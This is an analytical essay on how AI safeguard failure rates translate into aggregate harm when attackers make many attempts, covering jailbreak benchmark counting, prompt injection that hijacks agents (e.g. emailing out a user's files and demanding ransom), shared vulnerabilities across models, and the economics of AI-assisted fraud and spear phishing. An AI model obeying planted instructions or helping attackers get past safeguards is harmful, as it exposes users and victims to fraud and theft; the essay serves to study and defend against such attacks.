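# Per-interaction and population-level robustness when attackers target many victims

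## What counts as an attempt, a victim and a success

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, calls an AI system robust if it behaves safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when people deliberately try to make it do harm. Developers mostly measure robustness per interaction, by checking whether the system's defences hold when one person tries once to get round them. Population-level robustness concerns the harm that still occurs when attackers try many times, against many people, and reuse whatever works. Attackers work this way in fraud, influence operations, phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords or other sensitive data) and attacks on the AI agents that read email and browse the web for their users.

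Safeguards are the measures that block misuse of an AI system: training that makes a model refuse, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and rules for closing accounts. Suppose a safeguard fails on 0.1% of attempts. An attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 1% chance of at least one success, while an attacker who makes a million can expect about 1,000 successes. The failure rate alone doesn't show how many attempts an attacker will make or what they gain from each success. One success might produce a message that fools one pensioner, or a script that the attacker sends to fifty thousand.

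### Successes out of what?

An attempt is one try by an attacker against a model's safeguards, a person or a person's AI agent. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed under stated test conditions. Published rates often use a denominator other than the number of attempts.

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures success in close to the plain sense of the word. Its rate is the fraction of a model's responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safeguards) that a judge classifies as violating. It also reports a baseline rate for the same requests without an attack, because a model may give violating answers even then.

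Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many jailbreak studies count goals instead. A goal is something like getting instructions for a phishing website. The tester may try each goal many times and count it as met if any try works, so the result is a success rate within k attempts. One study they re-examined reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The first figure came from 392 responses per goal and the second from one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the comparison cannot show which method is better.

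An attack can consist of nothing more than repeating a request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, without any trick. In their strictest published comparison, the success rate was 0% with one response per request. When they sent each request 100 times, unchanged, the same evaluator judged half of the requests successful, though some of the answers were incoherent.

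When the targets are people, success can be counted per message or per person. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a 15-month exercise in which a company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. The same 6,680 clicks gave a rate of 5.67% per email, but 32.10% of employees clicked at least once. Two thirds of the staff saw a warning above the emails. The other third made 3,964 of the clicks, so both rates would be higher in a workforce without warnings. After clicking, 3,747 employees did something dangerous, such as entering their credentials. A manager planning password resets needs that number, while one worried about an intruder on the network needs to know only that it is above zero. If one attacker had sent all the emails to break into the company, they would form a single campaign, which is a set of attempts by one attacker against many victims for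 one purpose, and the campaign success rate would be one out of one.

Crime statistics use yet other units. APWG, an industry association that collects phishing reports, counts each unique phishing website as one attack, even if criminals advertise it through thousands of customised links. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists 425,808 attacks for June 2026, along with 45,156 email campaigns, which APWG tells apart by subject line, and 552 targeted brands. None of these figures is a count of messages or victims. Attacks could rise because more people were defrauded or because criminals used more websites per victim.

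At its largest, an attempt can be a whole project. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. It counts a novice's efforts to cause large-scale harm as a "misuse attempt" only once they have lasted more than two weeks. Such a project could involve thousands of requests and, once the developer starts banning the novice, several accounts. Stopping 99% of requests is therefore very different from stopping 99% of projects.

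A reader can tell these cases apart only if the tester reports enough detail. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of AI evaluation, lists six things a safety test should specify. One is the attempt budget, meaning how many tries the attacker gets, together with the rule for when to stop. From these, a reader can tell whether a rate counts single attempts or success over many. Outside the laboratory, money, time or detection limits how many tries an attacker gets.

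The numerator, the number of successes, must be defined just as carefully. Nguyen and colleagues also tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. Across three models, it succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a rule that only looks for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% according to an AI judge that scores how specific and convincing the answer is. They read 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which would not help a criminal. Nobody had checked the judge's accuracy, so 2.7% may not be the true rate. The models tested are small and dated, but the counting problem still applies.

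Even a fully useful answer does not show that an attack would follow or harm anyone. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, divide risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating its consequences. A benchmark specifies the hazard and provides part of the frequency estimate. It does not measure whether criminals would bother to use the model this way or how much they would harm their victims.

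### Where the repeated attempts fall

Attackers can reach many victims by reusing a model's help, by messaging people in bulk, or by planting content for AI agents to read. Discussions of AI misuse often don't distinguish between these methods, but the repetition happens in a different place in each, and so do the chances to stop it.

In reused help, an attacker gets one useful answer from a model, such as a convincing bank alert or the code for a fake login page, and uses it on everyone they can reach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the developer of the Claude models, describes a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. The attempts against the safeguards all happen before the attacker contacts the first victim, and there may be only a few. The developer is the one who can block them, and Clymer and colleagues list its tools: refusal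 training, classifiers on requests and answers, identity checks on new accounts, bans, and quick fixes when someone finds a jailbreak. None of these can take back an answer the attacker already has.

Blocking 99% of requests may not prevent 99% of the harm. Suppose 1,000 scammers each need one good script, and a developer blocks each request with an independent 99% chance. If each scammer asks 100 times, about 63% of them get a script. If each asks 500 times, more than 99% do. Each successful scammer then writes to as many people as they would have without the safeguard, so at 500 requests each, the safeguard prevents less than 1% of the harm. It prevents even less if the scammers share scripts, because one is enough for all of them.

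Real attackers may be less patient. Clymer and colleagues consider how much time evading safeguards adds to a project, and how many people would still go through with it. If the scammers all gave up after three requests, only about 3% would get a script, and the same safeguard, which blocks 99% of requests, would prevent about 97% of the harm.

All of this assumes that a scammer without a script sends nothing. But a refused scammer can write the message themselves or try another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. A developer's decision therefore changes only the marginal harm, which is the harm that would not have occurred without the deployment. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suspected that this was small for phishing emails. Reported phishing did not jump after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but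 it dropped suddenly in 2023. APWG attributed the drop to the closure of a free service for registering web domains, which would suggest that phishing was limited more by access to websites than by the ability to write messages. The figures stop in 2024 and concern written lures, so they do not show whether the marginal harm is also small for models that can hold a conversation or run an operation.

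In mass messaging, every email, text, call or advertisement is another attempt to deceive people, and each recipient may or may not fall for it. Many parties can stop an attempt: mail and phone companies, social media platforms, the firms that host fake websites, employers, banks that can hold a payment, and finally the recipient. The model's developer can see these attempts only if the attacker keeps using the model.

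OpenAI banned a network, very likely in Cambodia, that used its models to write and translate messages to scam targets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, whose operators combined manual prompting with an automated chatbot. Such an operation combines reused help with mass messaging. If every conversation needs fresh output, requests grow with the number of victims, and blocking 99% of them hinders the attacker much more than it would hinder someone who needs a single script. To estimate how much harm a block rate prevents, a developer would have to know how many victims each answer is used on.

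Planted content reaches people through their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a browser. In prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in content an agent reads, to make the agent act for them. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from a US government centre for AI testing, explains that this works because an agent generally receives its developer's instructions in the same input as outside material such as emails, files and web pages. Nothing in that input clearly separates what the agent should obey from what it should only read. The attacker writes the text once, and each time an agent reads it counts as another attempt, so a popular page could produce a million attempts without any further work. The users may never see the text. Those who can block it are the model's developer, the company that decides what the agent may do without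 asking, and whoever hosts the page or delivers the mail.

The unit in CAISI's test is a scenario in which an agent working on a legitimate task encounters text meant to divert it to a malicious one. Attacks on an agent running on a Claude model from late 2024 had an average success rate of 57% across five malicious tasks. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The average gives these tasks equal weight, so it is a poor guide to harm, and CAISI recommends looking at the tasks one by one.

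Planted content also makes it less safe to assume that attempts succeed or fail independently. If a million people use agents built on the same model, a text that hijacks one of them will probably hijack many. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one weakness makes many attempts succeed together. A 0.1% failure rate could therefore mean that each planted text hijacks about 1,000 of the million agents that read it, or that one text in 1,000 hijacks all million and the rest do nothing. Common-mode failures can also extend beyond a single product. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a contest in which over 400 people attacked 13 leading models. They found at least one working attack on every model, and some families of attacks often carried over from one model to another.

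### How successes turn into harm

Aggregate harm is the total harm across all victims over a stated period. The kind of harm determines how this total grows with the number of successes. In the earlier example of a million independent attempts, if the developer halves the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, the expected number of successes falls from 1,000 to 500.

In ordinary consumer fraud, total harm is the sum of the victims' losses, so halving the failure rate halves the harm. If each victim loses $500, going from 1,000 victims to 500 cuts total losses from $500,000 to $250,000. Each additional reduction in the failure rate prevents more losses.

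If a single success would be catastrophic, cutting the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05% barely helps, because at either rate at least one of a million tries is almost certain to succeed. Reducing the chance of any success to 0.1% would require a failure rate of about one in a billion, unless someone can cut the number of tries. This applies to the projects Clymer and colleagues consider, in which one novice could cause large-scale harm.

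Other harms appear only past a threshold. Suppose an influence operation needs to change 800 votes to flip a close election, and each success changes one vote. Halving the attack's success rate, so that it changes 500 votes instead of 1,000, would prevent it from flipping the result. If the operation needed only 300 votes, the same reduction would not affect the outcome.

The same technique can cause losses that add up across victims, or it can achieve the attacker's goal with a single success. When a phishing email captures a shopper's password, that shopper loses some money, and each further victim adds to the total. If someone who administers a hospital's network opens the same email, that may be the only success the attacker needs.

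## How small failure rates add up over many attempts

If attackers make N attempts, each with the same chance p of succeeding, they get N × p successes on average. This holds even if one success makes others more likely, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

The chance of at least one success does depend on such links. If N attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) uses this formula for an attacker who keeps trying to break into one organisation. When p is small, the result is close to 1 − e^(−Np), so it depends almost entirely on the expected number of successes, Np. The chance of at least one success is about 63% when Np is 1 and above 99%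 when Np is 5. The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance of no success shrinks more slowly if some requests are much harder to get past the safeguards than others.

### From a tolerated harm to a failure rate

A developer can start from the harm it will tolerate and use both formulas to solve for p. If attackers make a million attempts a year and each success costs a victim $500, a developer that tolerates $50,000 in yearly losses can accept 100 successes, so p can be at most 1 in 10,000.

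If one success would be a disaster and the developer tolerates a 1% chance of it, solving 1 − (1 − p)^1,000,000 = 0.01 gives a success rate per attempt, p, of about 1 in 100 million. That is 10,000 times stricter than the $50,000 limit for the same number of attempts, because the expected number of successes has to fall from 100 to 0.01.

| Success rate per attempt | Expected successes in a million attempts | Expected loss at $500 each | Chance of at least one success |
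|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $500,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $50,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $5,000 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | $500 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | $50 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | $5 | 1% |

Fraud losses fall in proportion to the attackers' success rate, but the chance of a disaster barely falls until attackers can expect only a few successes. Once they can expect well under one, each tenfold cut in the success rate lowers the chance of a disaster about tenfold. For both kinds of harm, if attackers try ten times as often, the success rate must be ten times lower to keep the harm the same.

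Some risk models for AI misuse set limits on expected harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack using four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues likewise multiply the expected number of misuse attempts by the chance of success and the damage. Ten certain deaths and a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths count the same under a limit on expected harm. A developer that would do more to prevent the mass death needs a separate limit on its probability.

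### When attempts succeed together

Clymer and colleagues state that they treat attempts as independent. This assumption does not distort their expected harm, because averages add up whether or not attempts are independent, but it greatly affects whether the harm is spread out or concentrated in bursts.

Suppose two systems each face a million attempts a day. In the steady system, every attempt has an independent 1% chance of succeeding. In the all-or-nothing system, a common-mode failure lets every attempt succeed on 1% of days, and no attempt succeeds on the other days. Both systems average 10,000 successes a day.

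The standard deviation measures how far the number of successes on a typical day is from that average. For the steady system, it is the square root of N × p × (1 − p), or about 100 successes. In the all-or-nothing system, all million attempts succeed or fail together, so the standard deviation is N times the square root of p × (1 − p), or about 99,500.

| | Steady system | All-or-nothing system |
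|---|---|---|
| Average successes per day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation | about 100 | about 99,500 |
| Chance of at least one success on a given day | almost 100% | 1% |
| Average successes on the worst 1% of days | about 10,270 | 1,000,000 |

The all-or-nothing system is far safer when measured by the chance of at least one success. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) gives a formula that covers both cases. If k attempts share hidden conditions, the chance of at least one success is 1 − E[P^k], where P is the chance that a single attempt fails under those conditions and E is the average over all conditions. In the all-or-nothing system, P is 1 on 99% of days and 0 on the rest, so the chance of at least one success is 1% however large k is. For a given average success rate, shared conditions that vary from day to day lower the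 chance of at least one success because they concentrate the successes in fewer days.

Tail loss, the average loss in the worst small share of periods, gives the opposite ranking. At $500 per victim, the worst 1% of days cost about $5.1 million each in the steady system and $500 million in the all-or-nothing one. A bank that refunds victims could budget for the steady system's losses of around $5 million a day. With the all-or-nothing system, it might pay nothing for months and then owe $500 million at once. But if a single successful attack would be a disaster, the all-or-nothing system is safer, because attacks succeed against the steady one every day.

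A fault shared by all users does not average out as more users are added. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove this for a group of AI agents, each of which can suffer losses from a fault common to all and losses of its own. As the group grows, the agents' own losses average out, but the common fault causes the tail loss per agent to settle above the average loss. If the fault occurs at most 1% of the time, it adds 100 times as much to the loss in the worst 1% of periods as it adds to the average loss. In the example above, a fault present on one day in 1,000 would cause an average of 1,000 successful attacks a day over all days, and 100,000 a day over the worst 1% of days.

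Few real systems fail all at once, but even a weak correlation between attempts has a large effect at this scale. If the outcomes of any two of N attempts have a correlation of r, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1) × r. A correlation of 0.0001 would raise the steady system's standard deviation from about 100 successes to about 1,000. In a test of 300 attempts, the same correlation would raise it by about 1.5%, which a tester would be very unlikely to notice.

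### Why users of one model share its weaknesses

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest if everyone plants the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) considered employers and lenders, and showed that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall even when it is more accurate than what each member would have used alone. This can happen without any sudden shock. The comparison with crop disease fits security more closely. A few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education (*International AI Safety Report 2026*), so one vulnerability can affect all of these sectors at once.

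The shared weakness can lie outside the model itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which covers AI agents from an insurer's point of view, also lists poisoned training data that reaches several developers and flaws in widely used standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools. Two companies that bought their models from different developers could still suffer losses on the same day.

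Using different models helps only if they fail in different ways, and the evidence suggests that their failures overlap a good deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 four-option exam questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may only mean that certain wrong answers are tempting, and the study measured exam mistakes rather than security vulnerabilities.

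A closer parallel comes from software, where Knight and Leveson tested in the 1980s whether separately written versions of a program fail independently and found that they do not. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a recent repeat by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who used five coding agents and 23 models to produce 48 versions of the same program. Diversity helped, but the failures still overlapped substantially.

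*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that in a public prompt injection contest, a group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and achieved 21 of the 41 malicious goals.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured the overlap between models' vulnerabilities by counting how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. For eight models from five developers, the average was 5.4 attacks per harmful request. They then trained the models further on the outputs of another model, DeepSeek-R1, which is a common way to pass on skills cheaply. The average fell to 4.1, and then to 3.8 after another round of training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. In a group of six models that were more closely related, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then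 to 1.7.

Part of the decline could be because the extra training made each model easier to break. In a separate group of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3%, but the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15%, so the models' weaknesses also seem to have become more alike. The attack counts are upper limits, since a better search might find attacks that break more models at once.

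Suppose the million daily attempts fall evenly on ten different models, each with its own independent 1% of days on which every attempt against it succeeds. The average stays at 10,000 successes a day. On the worst 1% of days, the average falls from a million successes to about 144,000, so diversity would protect the bank that refunds victims. But the chance of at least one success on a given day rises from 1% to nearly 10%, because any of the ten models might fail, and this would be worse for anyone who fears a single success.

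Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people worry too much about monoculture and that the comparison with farming is not enough to condemn it. Their main example is hiring. If every employer uses the same algorithm, the number of jobs stays the same, so no more people end up without work. This argument does not carry over to fraud or hijacked agents, because the number of victims is not fixed and an attack that works on twice as many people can harm twice as many.

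They also note that problems may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions, and this point does carry over. When a developer repairs a widely used model, the repair protects all of that model's users at once, whereas ten developers would have to find and fix ten separate weaknesses. If the developer of the all-or-nothing system could fix each failure within an hour, a bad day would produce about 42,000 successes instead of a million, but the chance of at least one success would still be 1%. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) also found in simulations that faster repair could shorten a compromise without making it less likely.

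### When the number of attempts depends on the success rate

So far the attackers have made a million attempts regardless of the results, but real attackers would adapt. Against the all-or-nothing system, they could send one test message each morning and continue only if it worked. If they then sent ten million messages on each bad day, they would average 100,000 successes a day instead of 10,000, with about a tenth of the attempts, even though the system would be exactly as robust as before.

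A better defence also changes how often attackers try. In Ebel and Mitra's model, an attacker needs one success to win a prize, pays a fixed cost for each attempt, and chooses the number of attempts that maximizes expected profit. As each attempt becomes less likely to succeed, the attacker at first tries more often to compensate, then gives up.

Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 times the cost of an attempt. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, their formula gives about 44 attempts and a 99% chance of a break-in. If the defender cuts the success rate to 1%, the attacker makes about 230 attempts, and the chance of a break-in falls only to 90%. A defender who assumed the attacker would still make 44 attempts would wrongly expect it to fall to 36%.

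If the defender cuts the success rate again, to just under 0.1%, assuming a fixed 230 attempts leads to the opposite mistake of overestimating the risk. That assumption gives a break-in chance of about 21%, but in the model the attacker no longer expects a profit from even one attempt and stops, so the chance drops to zero. The model assumes that the attacker knows the success rate and pays for all attempts in advance. An attacker who had to discover the rate by trying might continue for a while after further attempts stopped being worthwhile.

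Fraudsters gain from every victim, so they will keep sending messages as long as the average attempt is profitable. In the earlier example, a developer could tolerate a p of 1 in 10,000 because attackers made a million attempts a year. If the developer reached that target by cutting p tenfold, and the fraudsters responded by sending ten times as many messages, losses would be $500,000, the same as before. The N in a robustness target should therefore be the number of attempts attackers will make once the defence is in place, which the developer may not be able to tell from past records.

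Clymer and colleagues keep the number of attempts fixed, even when they simulate a common-mode failure, in which someone discovers a universal jailbreak (a method that gets any request past the safeguards) and all the safeguards stop working at once. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, because the large projects they have in mind take a long time. A developer that can respond within a month would be in time. But if news of the jailbreak led more people to try, the developer would have less time. It would have almost no time to stop a fraudster who can use a model's answer on the same day.

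Better AI can also raise N and p together. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that the AI systems available at the time increased the risk in seven of them. The increase came from a combination of the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. If AI raised each of the first three by 50%, expected harm would more than triple, but a test that measured only the chance of success would show a 50% increase. For one of the nine kinds of attack, they asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates, and the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

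A model can attract attackers because many people use it. Suppose an attacker could make a profit of $50,000 by robbing one small company, or spend $1 million to break a shared model whose users are worth $10 each. Nagaraj and Lee model the attacker as choosing the more profitable target, which is the shared model once it has more than 105,000 users. When they also let the attacker decide how much effort to invest, the chance of a shared failure grows in proportion to the number of users until it reaches its maximum. Before that point, doubling the number of users doubles both the chance of a failure and the number of people it affects, so the expected harm quadruples.

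This result assumes that a popular model costs no more to break than an obscure one, but a developer with more users can often afford better defences. If those defences doubled the cost of breaking the shared model to $2 million, the attacker would prefer attacking the small company until the shared model had 205,000 users.

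## What limits how many attempts an attacker makes

Cormac Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that most people cannot have a determined attacker who tries one method after another until something works, although security advice often assumes one. When he wrote, the internet had about two billion users. Even if there had been two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers worldwide, each would have had 1,000 users to target. An attacker who targets many people can therefore put only a little effort into each.

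Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out the consequences of this in several papers, some with Dinei Florêncio. Their account matters for robustness targets because it predicts how the number of attempts changes when a defence improves or an attack gets cheaper.

### The average attempt has to pay

Attackers who want money will keep going only while an attempt earns more on average than it costs. The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and turning account access into money. If a share p of attempts succeed, each success brings in V dollars, and each attempt costs c dollars, the attack is profitable when p × V is greater than c, so the break-even success rate is c/V. An attacker who spends $1 per attempt and takes $100 from each victim must succeed in more than 1% of attempts to profit.

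If one careless employee can let an intruder into a company network, the network is only as secure as its weakest link. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that someone who attacks a whole population faces the sum of everyone's defences instead. Suppose an attacker spends $1 on each of 1,000 people and takes $100 from each of the 15 who are careless, but can't tell in advance who they are. The attack costs $1,000 and brings in $1,500. If six of the 15 become more careful, it brings in only $900, and the attacker gives up. This also spares the other nine, who are as careless as ever. A safeguard that works for only some people can therefore protect everyone if it makes the average attempt lose money.

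Florêncio and Herley use this to explain why so many people neglect precautions and come to no harm. An attacker who learns the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the total cost. Mass phishing emails and viruses are examples. In a non-scalable attack, the cost grows in proportion to the number of people attacked. He considers most kinds of attack non-scalable, including long confidence tricks and spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a message to its recipient.

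An attacker who spends effort on each target has to pick people worth much more than average. According to Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), this works only if value is concentrated in a few people and the attacker can see who they are. Wealth meets the first condition. Fewer than 2% of people in the US had above-average wealth, so a targeted attacker would ignore nearly everyone else.

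### Finding the people worth attacking

A viable target is someone who would fall for the attack and earn the attacker a profit. Attackers can't see who is viable, so they rely on signs such as a person's address or occupation. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to make money. Herley divides 1/20 by 1/10,000 and concludes that the signs must be 500 times more common among viable people than among everyone else. In a city of a million people, 100 would be viable. Even if all 100 showed the sign, at most 1,900 of the other 999,900 could show it for 1 attack in 20 to make money.

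Few tests are that accurate. Herley compares the attacker's problem with mammograms, which flag about 94% of women who have breast cancer and 6.5% of those who don't. A positive result is therefore only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among those without it. Doctors also had millions of past cases to learn from, while a criminal has to find some victims before learning how to recognize them.

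A sign also becomes less useful as viable targets get rarer. Suppose 1 person in 100 is viable, and 90% of the people who show a certain sign are viable. The sign turns odds of 1 to 99 into odds of 9 to 1, so it must be 891 times more common among viable people than among others. If only 1 person in 100,000 is viable, the same sign turns odds of 1 to 99,999 into odds of about 1 to 112, or a chance of about 0.9%. Herley prints 0.09% because his approximation works only when the resulting chance is small, and 90% is not small. His conclusion still holds, since the chance falls from 90% to less than 1%.

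When viable targets get rarer, an attacker has to be choosier, so the number of victims falls even faster than the number of viable targets. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* models an attacker whose net gain from a viable target is nine times the cost of an attempt. Shown one viable person and one other, this attacker can pick out the viable one 90% of the time. If 10% of the population is viable, the most profitable plan reaches 82% of the viable people. If only 1% is viable, the most profitable plan reaches 34% of them. A tenfold drop in viable people therefore leads to a 24-fold drop in victims.

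This gives developers another reason to care whether their users share a weakness. Suppose the attacker needs 20 different attacks to cover the viable 1%, because each attack works on only a twentieth of them. In Herley's model, the most profitable plan would then reach only 2% of the viable people instead of 34%.

### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

Emails that promise a share of a Nigerian fortune are so notorious that most recipients laugh at them. Herley found that 51% of the emails on a website that collects them named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named other West African countries. He asks why scammers who lie about everything else don't name a less suspicious country.

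He argues that the email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a correspondence that takes hours of work, which is wasted if the person backs out before paying. An absurd story reduces this waste by putting off almost everyone except the people most likely to pay.

Suppose corresponding with each person who replies takes $20 worth of work, and each victim pays $2,000. A plausible email draws 10,000 replies, and 50 of those people pay. The scammer takes in $100,000 but spends $200,000. An absurd email draws only 500 replies, and 25 of those people pay. The scammer takes in $50,000 and spends $10,000, making a profit of $40,000 from half as many victims.

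If volunteers sent 2,000 false replies to the absurd email, the scammer would spend another $40,000 on correspondence and lose the entire profit. Herley suggests that defenders could waste attackers' effort in this way, for example by creating fake online bank accounts.

A scam that is profitable on average can still fail if the scammer runs out of money first. At $20 per attempt, a starting budget of $10,000 pays for 500 attempts. If 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the scammer has a roughly 60% chance of running out before the first victim pays. Herley concludes that attackers with small budgets have to limit themselves to the targets most likely to pay, and so leave alone even more people who would have fallen for the scam.

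### Turning access into money

Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen bank password still needs a way to get the money out. Many thieves use money mules, who receive a transfer from the victim's account and send the money on by a route the bank can't reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice before transfers start to bounce. Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft much more than the supply of passwords does. That would explain why stolen credentials reportedly sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

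When attackers can't exploit all their successful attacks, making a system more robust may not reduce losses. Suppose a gang steals 10,000 passwords a month but has only enough money mules to empty 100 accounts. A safeguard that stops 90% of the thefts still leaves the gang with 1,000 passwords, ten times as many as it can use, so losses stay the same. If banks caught half the mules, losses would halve.

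In the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, host Patrick McKenzie describes how scammers get around banks by having victims pay in gift cards or cryptocurrency. Anyone who can move $500 with a gift card can move $50,000 by doing it 100 times, and McKenzie thinks card companies are bad at noticing. Moving the money therefore limits attackers less when victims send it themselves than when a thief has to empty their accounts.

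In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) examined cybercriminal forums and chat channels, using a collection of more than 100 million posts. They describe cashing out, administration and customer management as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. They found little sign that AI had disrupted these businesses by early 2026. Its main effect was on schemes that were already highly automated, such as social media bots and search-result manipulation, and on some romance scams. Writing better messages does not remove the barrier they describe, but a model that can run accounts and handle customers might.

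### When AI does the talking

In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) replied to Herley's explanation of the Nigerian emails. They agreed that scammers were short of the labour needed to persuade people who replied, and argued that language models would supply it.

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) measured what this labour now costs. Ten AI models played a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for all or half of a $70 delivery fee in advance. The 1,200 conversations cost about $18, including the cost of having the same models play the buyers. That is about 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents for each of the 737 payments. The buyers were prompted to want the furniture, so the payment rate is weak evidence of how often real people would pay. The conversations were also short, and a real scammer would still need marketplace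 accounts and a way to move the money.

If each correspondence costs 2 cents instead of $20, the plausible scam email becomes more profitable than the absurd one. The scammer spends $200 on the plausible email and earns almost $100,000, while the absurd one earns just under $50,000. The plausible email also finds twice as many victims. It is the better choice whenever a correspondence costs less than about $5, which is hundreds of times the cost of Squire's conversations. The 2,000 false replies that eliminated the scammer's profit would now cost $40 to answer.

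### What a personalised email costs

Herley classed spear phishing as non-scalable because someone has to research each recipient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that does the research and writes the email. In their trial, about 54% of recipients clicked a link, whether the tool or human experts wrote the email. They then modelled whether such emails would be profitable.

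The expected revenue from an email is the chance of a click, times the chance that a click leads to a payment, times the size of the payment. Heiding and colleagues had no good data on how often clicks lead to payments, so they borrowed the median rate from marketing, 2.35%. Multiplied by the click rate, this gives a success rate of about 1.3% per email. They used industry estimates to set the gain from each success at $136, so an email brings in about $1.70 on average.

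The cost of an email is the attacker's time, valued at the local wage, plus any fixed costs. (The paper's formula subtracts the fixed costs, but its results add them.) At the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, a human expert who needs 30 minutes spends about $2.75 per email. The AI attacker uses one minute of human time and pays five cents in fixed costs, for a total of about 14 cents. One of the five cents pays for web domains, because spam filters start to block a domain after about 100 emails.

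Dividing these costs by $136 gives break-even success rates of 2.0% of emails for the human expert and 0.10% for the AI attacker. At the modelled rate of 1.3%, the human expert loses about $1 per email, while the AI attacker makes about $1.58.

The effect of a safeguard depends on how far an attacker is above break-even. This comparison of the two uses the highest payment rate that Heiding and colleagues consider, 7.9% of clicks, at which both make a profit. It assumes that a safeguard stops 60% of the emails that would have succeeded.

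| | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per email | $2.75 | $0.14 |
| Break-even success rate | 2.0% | 0.10% |
| Success rate without the safeguard | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Profit per email without the safeguard | $3.08 | $5.64 |
| Success rate with the safeguard | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Profit per email with the safeguard | −$0.42 | $2.17 |
| Share of successes a safeguard must stop to remove the profit | 53% | 98% |

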